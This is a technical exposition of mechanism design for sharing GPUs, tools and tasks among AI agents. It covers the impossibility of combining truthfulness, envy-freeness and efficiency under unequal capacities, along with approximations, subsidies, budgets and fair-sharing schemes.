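Nisan's example depends on an agent that needs two items together. Subadditive valuations rule out such agents, because a bundle is never worth more than the sum of its parts. Cohen and colleagues conjectured that if the coordinator is willing to pay subsidies, a suitable mechanism exists for all subadditive valuations, including those of agents with limited capacities.

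Feldman and Lai disproved the conjecture by showing that no mechanism is efficient, truthful and envy-free, however large the subsidies, when capacities can differ and there are at least three agents and three items. Their proof uses only capacities of 1 and 2, so limiting agents to small capacities does not avoid the impossibility unless the capacities are also equal.

They search for payments with a linear program, a set of linear inequalities that a computer can solve or show to be unsolvable. The unknowns are the values of $h_i$, one for each agent and each combination of the other agents' reports. At each profile, every pair of agents contributes one of Pápai's inequalities, whose limit is known once the profile and the efficient allocation are fixed. The designer picks a finite set of profiles and looks for values that satisfy all the inequalities. If none exist for this set, none exist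 for the full range of profiles either. As with the combined graph of truthfulness and envy arcs, there is no solution exactly when some of the inequalities form a cycle whose limits have a negative sum.

Below is a cycle of this kind that is short enough to check by hand. It is not taken from Feldman and Lai. It has 14 profiles. Agents 1 and 2 each have a capacity of 1, and agent 3 has a capacity of 2. Each list of three numbers gives an agent's values for tools a, b and c. When two agents "split" two tools, each gets one, and it does not matter which.

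| Step | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Efficient allocation | Condition | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 20, 16 | 6, 0, 0 | 0, 12, 7 | 1 gets c, 2 gets a, 3 gets b | 1 does not envy 3 | −8 |
| 2 | 0, 20, 16 | 6, 0, 0 | 0, 5, 0 | 1 gets c, 2 gets a, 3 gets b | 3 does not envy 1 | 16 |
| 3 | 6, 6, 0 | 6, 0, 0 | 0, 5, 0 | 1 gets b, 2 gets a | 1 does not envy 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 6, 6, 0 | 8, 8, 0 | 0, 5, 0 | 1 and 2 split a and b | 2 does not envy 3 | 0 |
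| 5 | 6, 6, 0 | 8, 8, 0 | 7, 7, 0 | 2 and 3 split a and b | 3 does not envy 2 | 1 |
| 6 | 6, 6, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 7, 7, 0 | 3 gets a and b | 2 does not envy 1 | 0 |
| 7 | 20, 20, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 7, 7, 0 | 1 and 3 split a and b | 1 does not envy 3 | −13 |
| 8 | 20, 20, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 1 gets a or b, 3 gets c | 3 does not envy 2 | 0 |
| 9 | 20, 20, 0 | 20, 0, 20 | 0, 0, 1 | 1 gets b, 2 gets a, 3 gets c | 2 does not envy 3 | −19 |
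| 10 | 20, 20, 0 | 20, 0, 20 | 14, 0, 14 | 1 gets b, 2 and 3 split a and c | 3 does not envy 2 | 6 |
| 11 | 20, 20, 0 | 0, 13, 0 | 14, 0, 14 | 1 gets b, 3 gets a and c | 2 does not envy 1 | 7 |
| 12 | 20, 0, 20 | 0, 13, 0 | 14, 0, 14 | 2 gets b, 1 and 3 split a and c | 1 does not envy 3 | −6 |
| 13 | 20, 0, 20 | 0, 13, 0 | 0, 12, 7 | 1 gets a, 2 gets b, 3 gets c | 3 does not envy 2 | 1 |
| 14 | 20, 0, 20 | 6, 0, 0 | 0, 12, 7 | 1 gets a, 3 gets b and c | 2 does not envy 1 | 14 |

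In step 1, the efficient allocation has a total value of 16 + 6 + 12 = 34. If agents 1 and 3 swapped tools, the total would be 33. Agent 3 has tool b, which is worth 12 to it and 20 to agent 1, so $h_1 - h_3$ can be at most −8. Only agent 3's report changes in step 2, and $h_3$ does not depend on that report, so $h_3$ has the same value in both steps and cancels when we add the two inequalities.

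The same cancellation happens at every later step, because the agent named second in each condition is the one whose report changes next. After step 14, agent 1's report changes back to the one in step 1, so the remaining unknowns cancel too. The left sides of the 14 conditions then add up to 0, and the limits on the right add up to −1. This would require 0 to be at most −1, so no payments can satisfy all 14 conditions.

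Agent 3 never has a use for more than two of the tools, so the same list works whenever its capacity is above 1. Adding agents that report zeros, or tools that nobody wants, does not affect the result.

The list also gives a minimum amount of envy at these profiles. The amounts by which any VCG mechanism breaks the 14 conditions must add up to at least 1, so the largest must be at least 1/14, or about 0.07. That is small next to tool values of up to 20, although other sets of profiles might force more envy. The proof therefore leaves open whether a VCG mechanism could keep envy small at every profile.

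### Diminishing returns in general

A valuation is submodular if having more items never makes an additional item worth more to the agent. This holds for most resources that can substitute for one another. For example, a fifth GPU usually speeds up a job less than the second did, and a third search tool adds less than the first.

Valuations with limited capacity are submodular, so a mechanism that was truthful, envy-free and efficient for all submodular valuations would also have to be so for limited capacities. Feldman and Lai conclude that no such mechanism exists for submodular or subadditive valuations. The result also covers gross substitutes, which include every valuation with limited capacity. Market-clearing item prices always exist for gross substitutes, but they cannot also make honest reporting every agent's best choice.

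Goko and colleagues apply the result to a coordinator that pays subsidies to agents and never charges them. Even with unlimited money, the coordinator cannot guarantee truthfulness, envy-freeness and efficiency together when agents have submodular valuations in which extra items never reduce value. They credit Pápai with an earlier, weaker result for the broader class of all valuations in which extra items never reduce value, including those of agents that need several items together.

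Goko and colleagues also identify a large exception, matroidal valuations, for which they construct a mechanism with all three properties. Valuations are matroidal if they are submodular and each extra item adds either 0 or 1 to the value of a bundle. For instance, an agent might find only some tasks acceptable and have one limit on how many it can take on in the morning and another for the whole day. Yes-or-no values with limited capacities are a special case. The impossibility for submodular valuations therefore depends on agents being able to value items by different amounts.

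Subsidies alone can eliminate envy for a much wider range of valuations if the coordinator already knows them. In *Subquadratic Subsidies for Nonnegative or Nonpositive Valuations*, Dupré la Tour and Suzuki (2026) assume that adding one item never changes a bundle's value by more than 1, and that no bundle has a negative value to any agent. They prove that some allocation can then be made envy-free with a total subsidy of order $n^{3/2}\sqrt{\log n}$ for $n$ agents, whatever the number of items. But the coordinator may choose an inefficient allocation, and the agents have no opportunity to lie.

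### What the proofs rule out

When AI agents differ in how many jobs, GPUs or tools they can use at once, a coordinator cannot guarantee truthfulness, envy-freeness and efficiency together for every profile the agents might report. At any single profile, however, an efficient allocation always has envy-free payments, and often the Clarke payments themselves cause no envy. If agent 1 in the first example wanted only tool a, and still valued it at 2, it would get tool a and pay 1 as before, but it would not envy agent 2, because tool b would be worthless to it. Seeing no envy over a run of profiles therefore does not contradict the theorems, and an operator can measure how often envy occurs among its own agents.

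Using Clarke payments by default and adjusting them only when the reports reveal envy can give an agent a reason to misreport. In the first example, the coordinator might cancel agent 1's payment of 1 when agent 1 reports (2, 2), so that both agents pay nothing and neither envies the other. But an agent 1 that wants only tool a could then falsely report (2, 2) and still get tool a, paying 0 instead of 1.

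The proofs also assume that an agent's possible values have no gaps between them, and that the coordinator must maximise total value for every combination of agents' values. Feldman and Lai leave open how much of that total a truthful and envy-free mechanism could achieve.

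## What can be given up when all three cannot be had?

When agents' capacities differ, an operator may have to accept a little envy, a small gain from lying or a lower total value. It can also protect some agents from envy and remove the reasons to lie only for the others.

### Small amounts of envy and small gains from lying

A mechanism is approximately envy-free, within a bound $e$, if no agent would gain more than $e$ by taking another's bundle and payment. It is approximately truthful, within a bound $t$, if no agent can gain more than $t$ by misreporting. In the earlier notation,

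$$u_i \;\geq\; v_i(a_j(v)) - p_j(v) - e \qquad\text{and}\qquad u_i \;\geq\; v_i(a_i(v')) - p_i(v') - t$$

for all agents, profiles and misreports. Setting $e$ and $t$ to zero gives back the exact properties.

Cohen and colleagues use their combined graph to find which bounds on envy and gains from lying a given allocation rule can achieve together. The weight of each arc limits how far one payment can exceed another. Tolerating envy up to $e$ adds $e$ to the weight of every envy arc, and tolerating gains from lying up to $t$ adds $t$ to the weight of every truthfulness arc. The pair $(e, t)$ is cycle-correcting if no cycle then has negative total weight. Payments that respect both bounds exist exactly when the pair is cycle-correcting, by the same proof as for the exact properties.

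A cycle with weight $w$, $k$ envy arcs and $l$ truthfulness arcs therefore requires

$$w + k e + l t \;\geq\; 0$$

The frontier consists of the cycle-correcting pairs in which neither bound can shrink unless the other grows. When there are finitely many profiles, the frontier is made of straight segments, because each cycle imposes one linear constraint.

### The frontier for the GPU pool

In the GPU pool example, agents 1 and 2 always have equal shares, and agent 3 does background work worth nothing. The rule has a cycle of four envy arcs and four truthfulness arcs whose weights sum to −0.08. The bounds $e$ and $t$ must therefore satisfy $-0.08 + 4e + 4t \geq 0$, so $e + t$ must be at least 0.02.

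Another cycle might demand more, but the payments below show that none does. Agent 3 always pays nothing.

| Reports of agents 1 and 2 | Exactly truthful: agent 1 pays | Exactly truthful: agent 2 pays | Exactly envy-free: each pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, low | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| High, low | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| Low, high | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| High, high | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

In the truthful version, the price of the extra tenth of the pool is 0.12 for agent 1 and 0.20 for agent 2, and neither gains by lying at these prices. Their payments differ by 0.02 at every profile, so one always envies the other by that amount. In the envy-free version they pay the same, but an agent can gain up to 0.02 by lying. For instance, if both agents have low values, agent 2 can report high and pay 0.18 for an extra tenth worth 0.20 to it.

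A weighted average of the two sets of payments has bounds on envy and gains from lying that are no worse than the same weighted average of the original bounds. An equal mix limits each to 0.01. The frontier is a straight line from 0.02 envy and no gains from lying to no envy and 0.02 gains from lying.

A truthful mechanism is usually a safer choice than an envy-free one. Agents have no reason to lie under it, so the bound of 0.02 applies to their real envy. Under the envy-free mechanism, an agent may lie to gain 0.02, and the absence of envy is guaranteed only for the preferences agents report.

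Still, an agent may not know enough to exploit the envy-free payments. When agent 2 has a low value, it gains 0.02 by reporting high if agent 1 reports low but loses 0.02 if agent 1 reports high, so it has to guess what agent 1 will report.

A coordinator can also let a property fail rarely instead of by a small amount. Goldberg and Hartline (2003), in *Envy-Free Auctions for Digital Goods*, study goods that a seller can copy without limit. Giving everybody a free copy would be efficient, truthful and envy-free, but it would earn nothing. They call an auction competitive if it always earns at least a constant fraction of the best possible revenue. According to *A Survey on Data Pricing* (2020), they show that no auction is truthful, envy-free and competitive, but a randomised auction can be competitive, always have one of the other two properties, and have the remaining one with probability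 $1-\varepsilon$.

### When there are many agents

Each agent has less influence on prices as the number of agents grows. *Strategy-proofness in the Large* (Azevedo and Budish, 2017) proves that an envy-free mechanism is approximately truthful when there are many agents, provided that the mechanism ignores agents' names and there are finitely many possible valuations and outcomes.

The argument splits the gain from a lie into two parts. The first comes from copying another agent's report and getting that agent's treatment, which the lying agent does not prefer if the mechanism is envy-free. The second comes from changing the overall mix of reports, but with $n$ agents this effect shrinks at a rate of nearly $1/\sqrt{n}$, so having a hundred times as many agents cuts the bound on the gain roughly tenfold.

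Payments can make any efficient allocation envy-free, so an operator with thousands of agents could keep efficiency and envy-freeness exact and settle for approximate truthfulness. But the bound covers only an agent's average gain from misreporting, and it assumes that the other agents' reports are independent draws from one distribution that gives every valuation some probability. An agent that knows the others' actual reports may gain much more.

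Azevedo and Budish illustrate this with an auction that sells every unit at one market-clearing price. Suppose there are two GPUs per agent, and every agent asks for two at a price of 100. Demand equals supply, so the price is 100. If one agent asks for a single GPU instead, demand is below supply at every positive price, and the price falls to zero, however many agents there are.

A guarantee for actual reports is possible if the designer knows more in advance. *Fairness and Incentives in Combinatorial Assignment* (Echenique, Erlanson and Vakarova, 2026) constructs a mechanism that assigns bundles by lottery, without payments. Whenever the reports are close to a mix of types that the designer specified beforehand, envy and gains from lying both shrink toward zero as the population grows.

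A coordinator can also keep truthfulness exact when the population is large. The mechanism in *The Generalized Random Priority Mechanism with Budgets* (Hashimoto, 2013) is truthful at every market size and can come close to an efficient, envy-free allocation as the market grows.

Jackson and Kremer (2003), in *Envy-Freeness and Implementation in Large Economies*, prove that if a rule treats identical agents equally, and agents in a large population have almost no reason to lie even after learning the general state of the market, then envy must vanish as the population grows. Truthfulness and envy-freeness therefore conflict mainly in small groups, such as a handful of agents sharing a few machines.

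### Trusted and untrusted agents

An operator may not need the same guarantee for every agent. It might trust its own agents to report honestly, because it wrote their instructions and can inspect their logs, while agents acting for outside customers may misreport. Cohen and colleagues show that a coordinator can protect the trusted agents from envy and give the untrusted agents no reason to lie if the allocation rule passes the two separate tests.

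The proof deletes arcs from the combined graph so that only envy arcs end at a trusted agent's vertex and only truthfulness arcs end at an untrusted agent's vertex. Truthfulness arcs connect vertices of the same agent, so any cycle containing an untrusted agent stays within that agent's vertices and consists only of truthfulness arcs. Any other cycle contains only trusted agents and envy arcs. The rule passes both separate tests, so neither kind of cycle can be negative, and suitable payments exist.

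The coordinator can also find these payments without the graph. It first charges the untrusted agents truthful payments. Then, at each profile, it takes a set of envy-free payments for the trusted agents and lowers them all by the same amount until no trusted agent envies an untrusted one. This works even with infinitely many profiles, but the coordinator may have to subsidise the trusted agents.

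In the GPU pool, suppose the operator trusts agents 2 and 3 but not agent 1. It can charge agents 1 and 2 the following equal amounts:

| Reports of agents 1 and 2 | Each pays |
|---|---|
| Low, low | 0 |
| High, low | 0.12 |
| Low, high | 0.16 |
| High, high | 0.16 |

Agent 1 cannot gain by lying, and no agent envies another. Agent 2 could gain up to 0.04 by lying, but the operator trusts it not to. When only one agent is untrusted, the coordinator can always prevent all envy, as in the earlier case where only one valuation was unknown.

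With two or more untrusted agents, some of them may have to envy others. For example, if the operator trusts only agent 3, agent 1 or agent 2 must envy the other by at least 0.02 at some profile.

The partition may protect the wrong agents from envy. Outside customers are the most likely to complain about a worse deal, yet they may now have grounds to envy the operator's own agents, especially if those agents receive subsidies. Cohen and colleagues suggest restoring some of the deleted arcs as long as no negative cycle appears, or adding a constant to the arcs' weights before restoring them. The second option limits how envious untrusted agents can be and how much trusted agents could gain by lying.

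### Selling everything as one bundle

If the operator insists on exact truthfulness and envy-freeness for every agent, it can give up efficiency instead. The simplest way is to sell all the resources as one bundle in a second-price auction. Each agent reports its value for the whole bundle, and the highest bidder gets everything.

This is the single-slot auction with a larger prize, so it is truthful and envy-free for the same reasons. Nobody receives a subsidy if values are never negative.

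Suppose also that an agent's value never falls when its bundle grows. Let $a^*$ be an efficient allocation among $n$ agents and $M$ the set of all items. Then

$$\sum_i v_i(a^*_i) \;\leq\; \sum_i v_i(M) \;\leq\; n \max_i v_i(M)$$

The auction achieves $\max_i v_i(M)$, which is at least $1/n$ of the best total. With $m$ indivisible items, at most $m$ agents can receive anything, so the auction also achieves at least $1/m$ of the best total. With eight agents and three GPUs, for example, it achieves at least a third.

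This auction's guarantee cannot be any higher. If each of $n$ agents wants a different tool and values it at 1, the best total value is $n$, but the auction gives every tool to one agent and achieves a total of 1. The auction does better when one agent values every item more than the others do. In the GPU pool, it gives the whole pool to agent 2, which is the efficient allocation.

When agents can send only limited information about their valuations, truthfulness alone already lowers the guarantees that known mechanisms achieve. According to *The Hardness of Dominant Strategy Mechanism Design, Revisited* (2026), the best known deterministic truthful mechanisms in this setting secure a fraction of order $(\log m)/m$ for general valuations, and of order $\sqrt{(\log m)/m}$ if a bundle is never worth more than the sum of its parts. For general valuations, the single bundle's guarantee of $1/m$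 is only a logarithmic factor below the best known, and the single bundle is also envy-free.

### Better guarantees for some kinds of demand

The question Feldman and Lai left open appears to have no published general answer, but guarantees much better than $1/n$ are possible in some cases.

One such case is limited capacity, the source of the conflict in the last section. Suppose every agent can use at least $c$ items and none can use more than $C$. The coordinator can give each agent at most $c$ items and charge Clarke payments as if every agent had capacity $c$. This makes all capacities effectively equal, so the earlier theorem of Cohen and colleagues applies, and the mechanism is truthful, envy-free and free of subsidies.

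The mechanism secures at least $c/C$ of the best total value. If each agent in an efficient allocation keeps only its $c$ most valuable items, it retains at least $c/C$ of its value, and the mechanism does at least as well as this trimmed allocation. For example, if some agents can use four GPUs and others eight, the mechanism secures at least half of the best total.

In the first example of the last section, agent 1 could use one tool and agent 2 could use both. If each agent is limited to one tool, the total value is 4, the same as in the efficient allocation, and neither agent pays anything. Selling the two tools as one bundle would give a total value of 3.

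Another advantage is that agents need not report their capacities, so they cannot gain by lying about them. The disadvantage is that the coordinator may have to leave some items idle that an agent could use, because handing them out afterwards could bring back envy and reasons to lie.

The limit doesn't help agents that need several items together. If an agent needs two GPUs and the limit is one, it gets nothing of value. If the pool has only two GPUs, selling them as a pair still secures half of the best total.

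Brânzei, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues (2016), in *Walrasian Pricing in Multi-unit Auctions*, find a strong guarantee for identical units, such as GPU-hours. Each agent has a fixed value per unit and a budget that the coordinator knows. The coordinator sets one price per unit and must give each agent a number of units that the agent likes best among those it can afford.

The All-or-Nothing mechanism sets the lowest price at which there are enough units to meet demand. Agents that value a unit at more than the price get as many as they can afford. An agent whose value exactly equals the price gets either as many as it can afford or none.

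Some units must stay unsold because selling them all can let an agent gain by misreporting its value. In one example, two agents each have a budget of 6 and value each of three units at 3. At any price below 3, each wants at least two units, so the price must be 3. If the coordinator sells all three, one agent gets two units and the other gets one. The agent with one unit could lower the price to 2.5 by reporting a value of 2.5. Its rival would still buy two, and the agent that misreported would get the third for 2.5 instead of 3. All-or-Nothing removes this incentive by leaving the third unit unsold.

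The mechanism achieves at least a fraction $1 - s^*$ of the best total value possible at any such price, where $s^*$ is the largest share of the units sold that one agent could obtain at the lowest workable price. If no agent could obtain more than a tenth, the loss is at most 10%. The problem is harder when one agent could obtain a large share. Brânzei and colleagues prove that with many units, no truthful mechanism with this kind of pricing can guarantee much more than half of the best total in every market.

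### How much there is to compute and check

To find the exact frontier for a particular rule, a designer has to work with the whole graph. Cohen and colleagues note that an algorithm can compute the best trade-offs in time polynomial in the size of the graph, but the graph grows exponentially with the number of agents. Five agents with ten possible reports each have $10^5 = 100{,}000$ profiles, which gives 500,000 vertices. Each vertex has four incoming envy arcs and nine incoming truthfulness arcs, so the graph has 6.5 million arcs.

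A computer can handle a graph of that size, but ten agents with ten possible reports each would need 100 billion vertices. The graph also grows when reports are more detailed. If five agents each rate three tools on a ten-point scale, each agent has 1,000 possible reports, and the graph has $5 \times 10^{15}$ vertices.

Symmetry can reduce the number of unknown payments. If the allocation rule does not depend on agents' names, each payment need only depend on the agent's own report and on how many of the other agents made each possible report. With five agents and ten possible reports each, this leaves 7,150 unknown payments instead of 500,000.

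Envy is easier to check than truthfulness in a mechanism already in use. With five agents, 20 comparisons show whether any agent envies another under a given set of reports. Testing truthfulness on the same reports means changing one agent's report at a time and rerunning the mechanism, 45 times in all, to see what the agent would have received from each lie. An operator with the code can do this offline, but an outside auditor who sees only the results cannot.

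Even the operator learns only about the profiles it tests. One profitable lie proves that a mechanism is not truthful, but finding none in last month's reports doesn't rule out profitable lies with other reports. Testing every profile in the five-agent example takes 4.5 million comparisons. For larger systems, the operator has to rely on a general proof and check that the software computes the allocation and payments that the proof assumes.

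## What if the coordinator has little money, or the agents have no use for it?

Payments can keep an agent honest only if paying makes it worse off, and quasi-linear utility assumes that each extra unit paid lowers the agent's utility by the same amount. Whether these conditions hold for an AI agent depends on what the coordinator takes from it. The coordinator might charge the agent's owner real money, take credits that would otherwise buy later compute, or subtract points from a score that the agent is instructed to maximise.

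### What an agent gives up when it pays

Real money fits the formula if the bill is small compared with the owner's wealth and the agent knows how much money a result is worth to the owner. If the owner says only "finish this tonight and spend at most 20 dollars", the agent knows its spending limit but not what finishing tonight is worth. It then has no reason to prefer paying 5 dollars to paying 15, and in a second-price auction it may as well bid 20 for any slot that helps.

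Points fit the formula exactly if an agent's instructions define its score as value minus points paid and the agent follows them. Points also cost the coordinator nothing, so it can easily pay the subsidies that are sometimes unavoidable when capacities are unequal. But points don't compensate anyone outside the system. If two customers' agents compete for a slot, the customer who loses it is worse off than the other, however many points the losing agent receives.

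*Asymptotic Subsidies for Envy-Free Allocation* (Wu, 2026) describes two computing systems that already use credits for repeated allocation. Karma gives a user credits when others borrow the unused part of that user's share, and users with larger balances get priority later. Quota Marketplace uses internal credits and changing prices to divide machine-learning training resources among teams.

A credit is worth only as much to an agent as what the agent can use it for. Suppose an agent has 10 credits, each good for one GPU-hour next week, but will need only 6 hours. It loses nothing by giving up the other 4 credits. If a slot today is worth as much to it as 3 of the hours it needs next week, it will bid up to 7 credits. A rival that needs all its credits and values the same slot at 5 hours will bid only 5, so a second-price auction gives the slot to the agent that values it less.

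Credits therefore come closest to quasi-linear utility when they don't expire and every agent expects to have a good use for all of them. Even then, the theorems so far cover only a single round. If agents can earn credits by leaving resources unused, an agent might understate its needs in one round to gain priority in a later one, so a designer has to check truthfulness across all rounds.

### Spending limits

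The formula does not hold for an agent with a spending limit, even if money has a constant value below the limit. An agent with budget $b$ has utility $v_i(a_i) - p_i$ when $p_i \leq b$, but it cannot pay more than $b$.

Suppose agent 1 values each of two GPUs at 10 and has a budget of 10. Agent 2 values each at 4, and the coordinator uses Clarke payments. If agent 1 reports its true values, it gets both GPUs, pays 8 and has a utility of 12. But if agent 2 valued each GPU at 6, agent 1 would be charged 12, which it cannot pay. Agent 1 could avoid this risk by never reporting a value above 10 for any bundle. But if agent 2 valued each GPU at 4, agent 1 would then get only one GPU, pay 4 and have a utility of 6. Agent 1's best report depends on what agent 2 reports, so the mechanism is no longer truthful.

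Other payment rules have similar problems. Bredereck and colleagues cite a proof by Borgs and colleagues that, when bidders have budgets, no nontrivial truthful auction of several units can sell every unit.

Budgets can also make envy-freeness impossible when the only money available is what the agents pay one another. In an example by Bredereck and colleagues, several agents want one item and none can afford to compensate the rest. Suppose four agents each value a slot at 3 and have a budget of 2. The winner can pay at most 2, which leaves it a utility of at least 1. To prevent envy, each of the other three must therefore receive at least 1, for a total of at least 3, which is more than the winner can pay.

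A budget of 2.25 would be enough. The winner would pay 2.25, the others would receive 0.75 each, and all four would have a utility of 0.75. Bredereck and colleagues prove that, for additive valuations, some allocation always has envy-free payments within budget if each of the $n$ agents has a budget of at least $1 - 1/n$ times its value for its favourite item.

With smaller budgets, the coordinator may have to give up some efficiency. In another of their examples, agent 2 values three tools at 6, 2 and 2, while agents 1 and 3 each value them at 4, 1 and 1. Agent 1 has a budget of 2 and the others have no money. The efficient allocation gives everything to agent 2, who has no money to compensate the others. The coordinator can instead give the best tool to agent 1 and the other two to agent 2, and have agent 1 pay 2 to agent 3. Nobody then envies anybody, but the total value drops from 10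 to 8.

For any given allocation, a linear program can quickly find suitable payments or show that there are none. Finding an allocation that has such payments is NP-hard in general. These results assume that agents report their values honestly.

### Paying an agent that wants nothing

When a coordinator can pay agents but cannot charge them, payments that prevent envy may not be enough to ensure truthfulness. Goko and colleagues show, with one item and two agents, that truthfulness can require paying an agent that has nothing to envy.

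Each agent either values the item at 1 or doesn't want it. Suppose both want it and the coordinator gives it to agent 1. Agent 2 must then receive at least 1, or it will envy agent 1.

Now suppose only agent 1 wants the item. An efficient rule gives it to agent 1, and agent 2 doesn't envy agent 1 for having it. But if agent 2 is paid nothing, it can claim to want the item and collect 1. To keep agent 2 honest, the coordinator has to pay it at least 1 here too.

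With Clarke payments, the coordinator would need no subsidy and would charge agent 1 when both agents want the item. If it can't charge agents, it has to promise them money first and then withhold it from those that benefit from the allocation. Goko and colleagues extend this idea to many items and many agents with matroidal valuations, such as yes-or-no values with limited capacities.

### The subsidised egalitarian mechanism

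Their mechanism begins with an allocation that is both efficient and as equal as possible. An allocation is Lorenz dominating if, for every number $k$, the $k$ worst-off agents together have at least as much value as the $k$ worst-off agents would have in any other allocation. When $k$ is the number of agents, this means that total value is as high as possible. An allocation is clean if every item adds value for the agent that has it. Clean Lorenz dominating allocations always exist for matroidal valuations, and the mechanism has two steps:

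1. The coordinator picks any clean Lorenz dominating allocation.
2. It pays 1 to each agent that meets two conditions. The agent has no more items than it would have in its worst clean Lorenz dominating allocation, and some other agent has more items than it does.

For example, suppose agents 1 and 2 both want only tool a, agent 3 wants tool b, and agent 4 wants tools c and d. The coordinator can give tool a to either of the agents that want it. If it picks agent 1, the outcome is:

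| | Receives | Fewest items it could have received | Subsidy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | a | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Agent 2 | Nothing | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Agent 3 | b | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Agent 4 | c and d | 2 | 0 | 2 |

If the coordinator picks agent 2 instead, agents 1 and 2 swap places and everybody's utility stays the same. This is true in general, because the number of items an agent receives differs by at most 1 between these allocations, and the subsidy makes up the difference.

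Agent 3 gets a subsidy although it would envy nobody without one. Paying only agent 2 would prevent envy in this example. But the smallest payments that also give agents no reason to lie depend on what the agents could have reported, and the number of possible combinations of reports to compare grows exponentially. The mechanism avoids this calculation by sometimes paying more than it needs to.

Goko and colleagues prove truthfulness from two results. First, an agent never does worse by reporting more of the items it really wants. Second, if an agent's report brings it a bundle and perhaps a subsidy, reporting an interest in only some of the bundle's items would leave it at least as well off as getting those items and the same subsidy. Instead of telling any given lie, an agent could report an interest in only the useful items that the lie would bring it. This is at least as good as the lie,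 by the second result, and telling the whole truth is at least as good as that, by the first.

The mechanism is therefore truthful, efficient and envy-free, and it runs in polynomial time. It pays no agent more than 1 and pays nothing to an agent with the largest bundle, so the total payment to $n$ agents is at most $n-1$. No mechanism can guarantee a smaller total, because if all the agents want the same single item, each of the $n-1$ who don't get it must receive 1.

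The guarantee depends on the coordinator's freedom to leave unwanted items unallocated, which is a problem if the items are tasks that somebody has to do. Suppose there are 60 tasks and two agents both say that they want only tasks 1 to 20. Each gets 10 of these, and one agent also gets at least 20 of the 40 unwanted tasks. Suppose that agent 1 gets tasks 21 to 40 in this way, and that it really wants tasks 1 to 40. It then has 30 tasks it wants. Had it been honest, the equal division would have given agent 2 tasks 1 to 20 and agent 1 only tasks 21 to 40. To remove the incentive to lie, the coordinator would have to pay an honest agent 1 a subsidy of at least 10. Goko and colleagues prove that the necessary subsidy grows in proportion to the number of items. If the agents are honest, the coordinator can hand out every item and still pay each agent at most 1.

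### How much money prevents envy

When values are not limited to 0 and 1, an efficient allocation can require large subsidies to prevent envy. Suppose agent 1 values each of 100 GPU-hours at 1 and agent 2 values each at 0.99. The efficient allocation gives all the hours to agent 1, so agent 2 needs a subsidy of 99. Splitting the hours equally needs no subsidy and lowers total value only from 100 to 99.5. For $m$ items worth at most 1 each, Goko and colleagues show that a truthful, efficient and envy-free mechanism may have to pay an agent as much as $m$, even when valuations are additive. A payment of $m$ per agent is always enough, because the coordinator can promise each agent $m$ and deduct its Clarke payment.

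Most research on small subsidies guarantees neither truthfulness nor efficiency, because it assumes honest reports and lets the coordinator choose whichever allocation needs the smallest subsidy to become envy-free. For additive valuations and goods worth at most 1 each, Brustle and colleagues proved in 2020 that a subsidy of at most 1 per agent is enough to eliminate envy. *Optimal Subsidy Bounds for Goods and Chores* (2026) extends this bound to items that some agents want and others would pay to avoid, such as a late shift. Because envy adds up along paths through the envy graph, the proof has to construct an allocation in which no path has a total weight above 1.

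When a bundle can be worth more or less than the sum of its parts, the known bounds are higher. Kawase and colleagues proved in 2024 that a total of $(n^2-n-1)/2$ is enough for three or more agents if extra items never reduce value and each adds at most 1. The newer bound of Dupré la Tour and Suzuki grows more slowly but has a large constant:

$$5\sqrt{2}\,(n-1)^{3/2}\sqrt{\log(4n)}$$

The older bound is lower until there are nearly 1,800 agents. The newer proof also shows only that a suitable allocation exists, without giving a fast way to find it.

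Agents may also have unequal entitlements, for example because their owners pay for different levels of service. *Whoever Said Money Won't Solve All Your Problems?* (Klein Elmalem, Aziz and colleagues, 2025) compares what agents receive per unit of entitlement. If three agents have entitlements of 1, 1 and 8, and additive values of at most 1 per item, the coordinator may need a total subsidy of 9, compared with 2 if their entitlements were equal.

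These are all worst cases. Wu calculates the typical subsidy for many agents whose values for items are random numbers between 0 and 1. With 1,000 agents and 2,300 items, the subsidy is about 700, because 700 agents get one item fewer than the other 300. With 2,000 items, the coordinator almost certainly needs no subsidy. A coordinator short of money could therefore leave 300 of the 2,300 items unused.

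The table assumes that one item changes a bundle's value by at most 1.

| Valuations | Subsidy that is enough | Does the result cover misreporting? |
|---|---|---|
| Matroidal | 1 per agent, $n-1$ in total (Goko and colleagues) | Yes, and the allocation is efficient |
| Additive or superadditive goods, with total value at most $m$ | $m$ per agent (Goko and colleagues) | Yes, and the allocation is efficient |
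| Additive, goods and chores | 1 per agent, $n-1$ in total (*Optimal Subsidy Bounds for Goods and Chores*) | No |
| Bundles never worth less than zero, or never more | Order $n^{3/2}\sqrt{\log n}$ in total (Dupré la Tour and Suzuki) | No |
| Unequal entitlements with total $W$ and minimum $w$, extra items never hurt | $(W/w - 1)\,m$ in total (Klein Elmalem and colleagues) | Only for superadditive valuations |

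### Sharing in fixed proportions

Some resources can be allocated without payments. *Dominant Resource Fairness* (Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, 2011) considers users who run many copies of the same task, each of which needs several resources in fixed proportions. Extra memory is useless to such a user without the processors to go with it.

In one example, two agents share 9 CPUs and 18 GB of memory. Each of agent 1's tasks needs 1 CPU and 4 GB, and each of agent 2's tasks needs 3 CPUs and 1 GB. An agent's dominant resource is the one for which it needs the largest fraction of the total supply. Agent 1's dominant resource is memory, because each of its tasks uses 2/9 of the memory and 1/9 of the CPUs. Agent 2's is CPUs, because each of its tasks uses 1/3 of the CPUs and 1/18 of the memory.

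Dominant Resource Fairness gives every agent the same fraction of its own dominant resource and makes that fraction as large as possible. If agent 1 runs $x$ tasks and agent 2 runs $y$, their fractions are equal when $2x/9 = y/3$. The CPUs run out first, when $x + 3y = 9$, so $x = 3$ and $y = 2$. Agent 1 gets 3 CPUs and 12 GB, agent 2 gets 6 CPUs and 2 GB, and each has two-thirds of its dominant resource. A scheduler can reach roughly this division by always starting the next task for the agent with the smallest dominant share.

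Neither agent envies the other, because agent 1 could run only half a task with agent 2's bundle, and agent 2 could run only one task with agent 1's. In general, if every agent's dominant share is $s$, no agent has more than a fraction $s$ of any resource. So each agent has at least as much of its own dominant resource as any other agent has.

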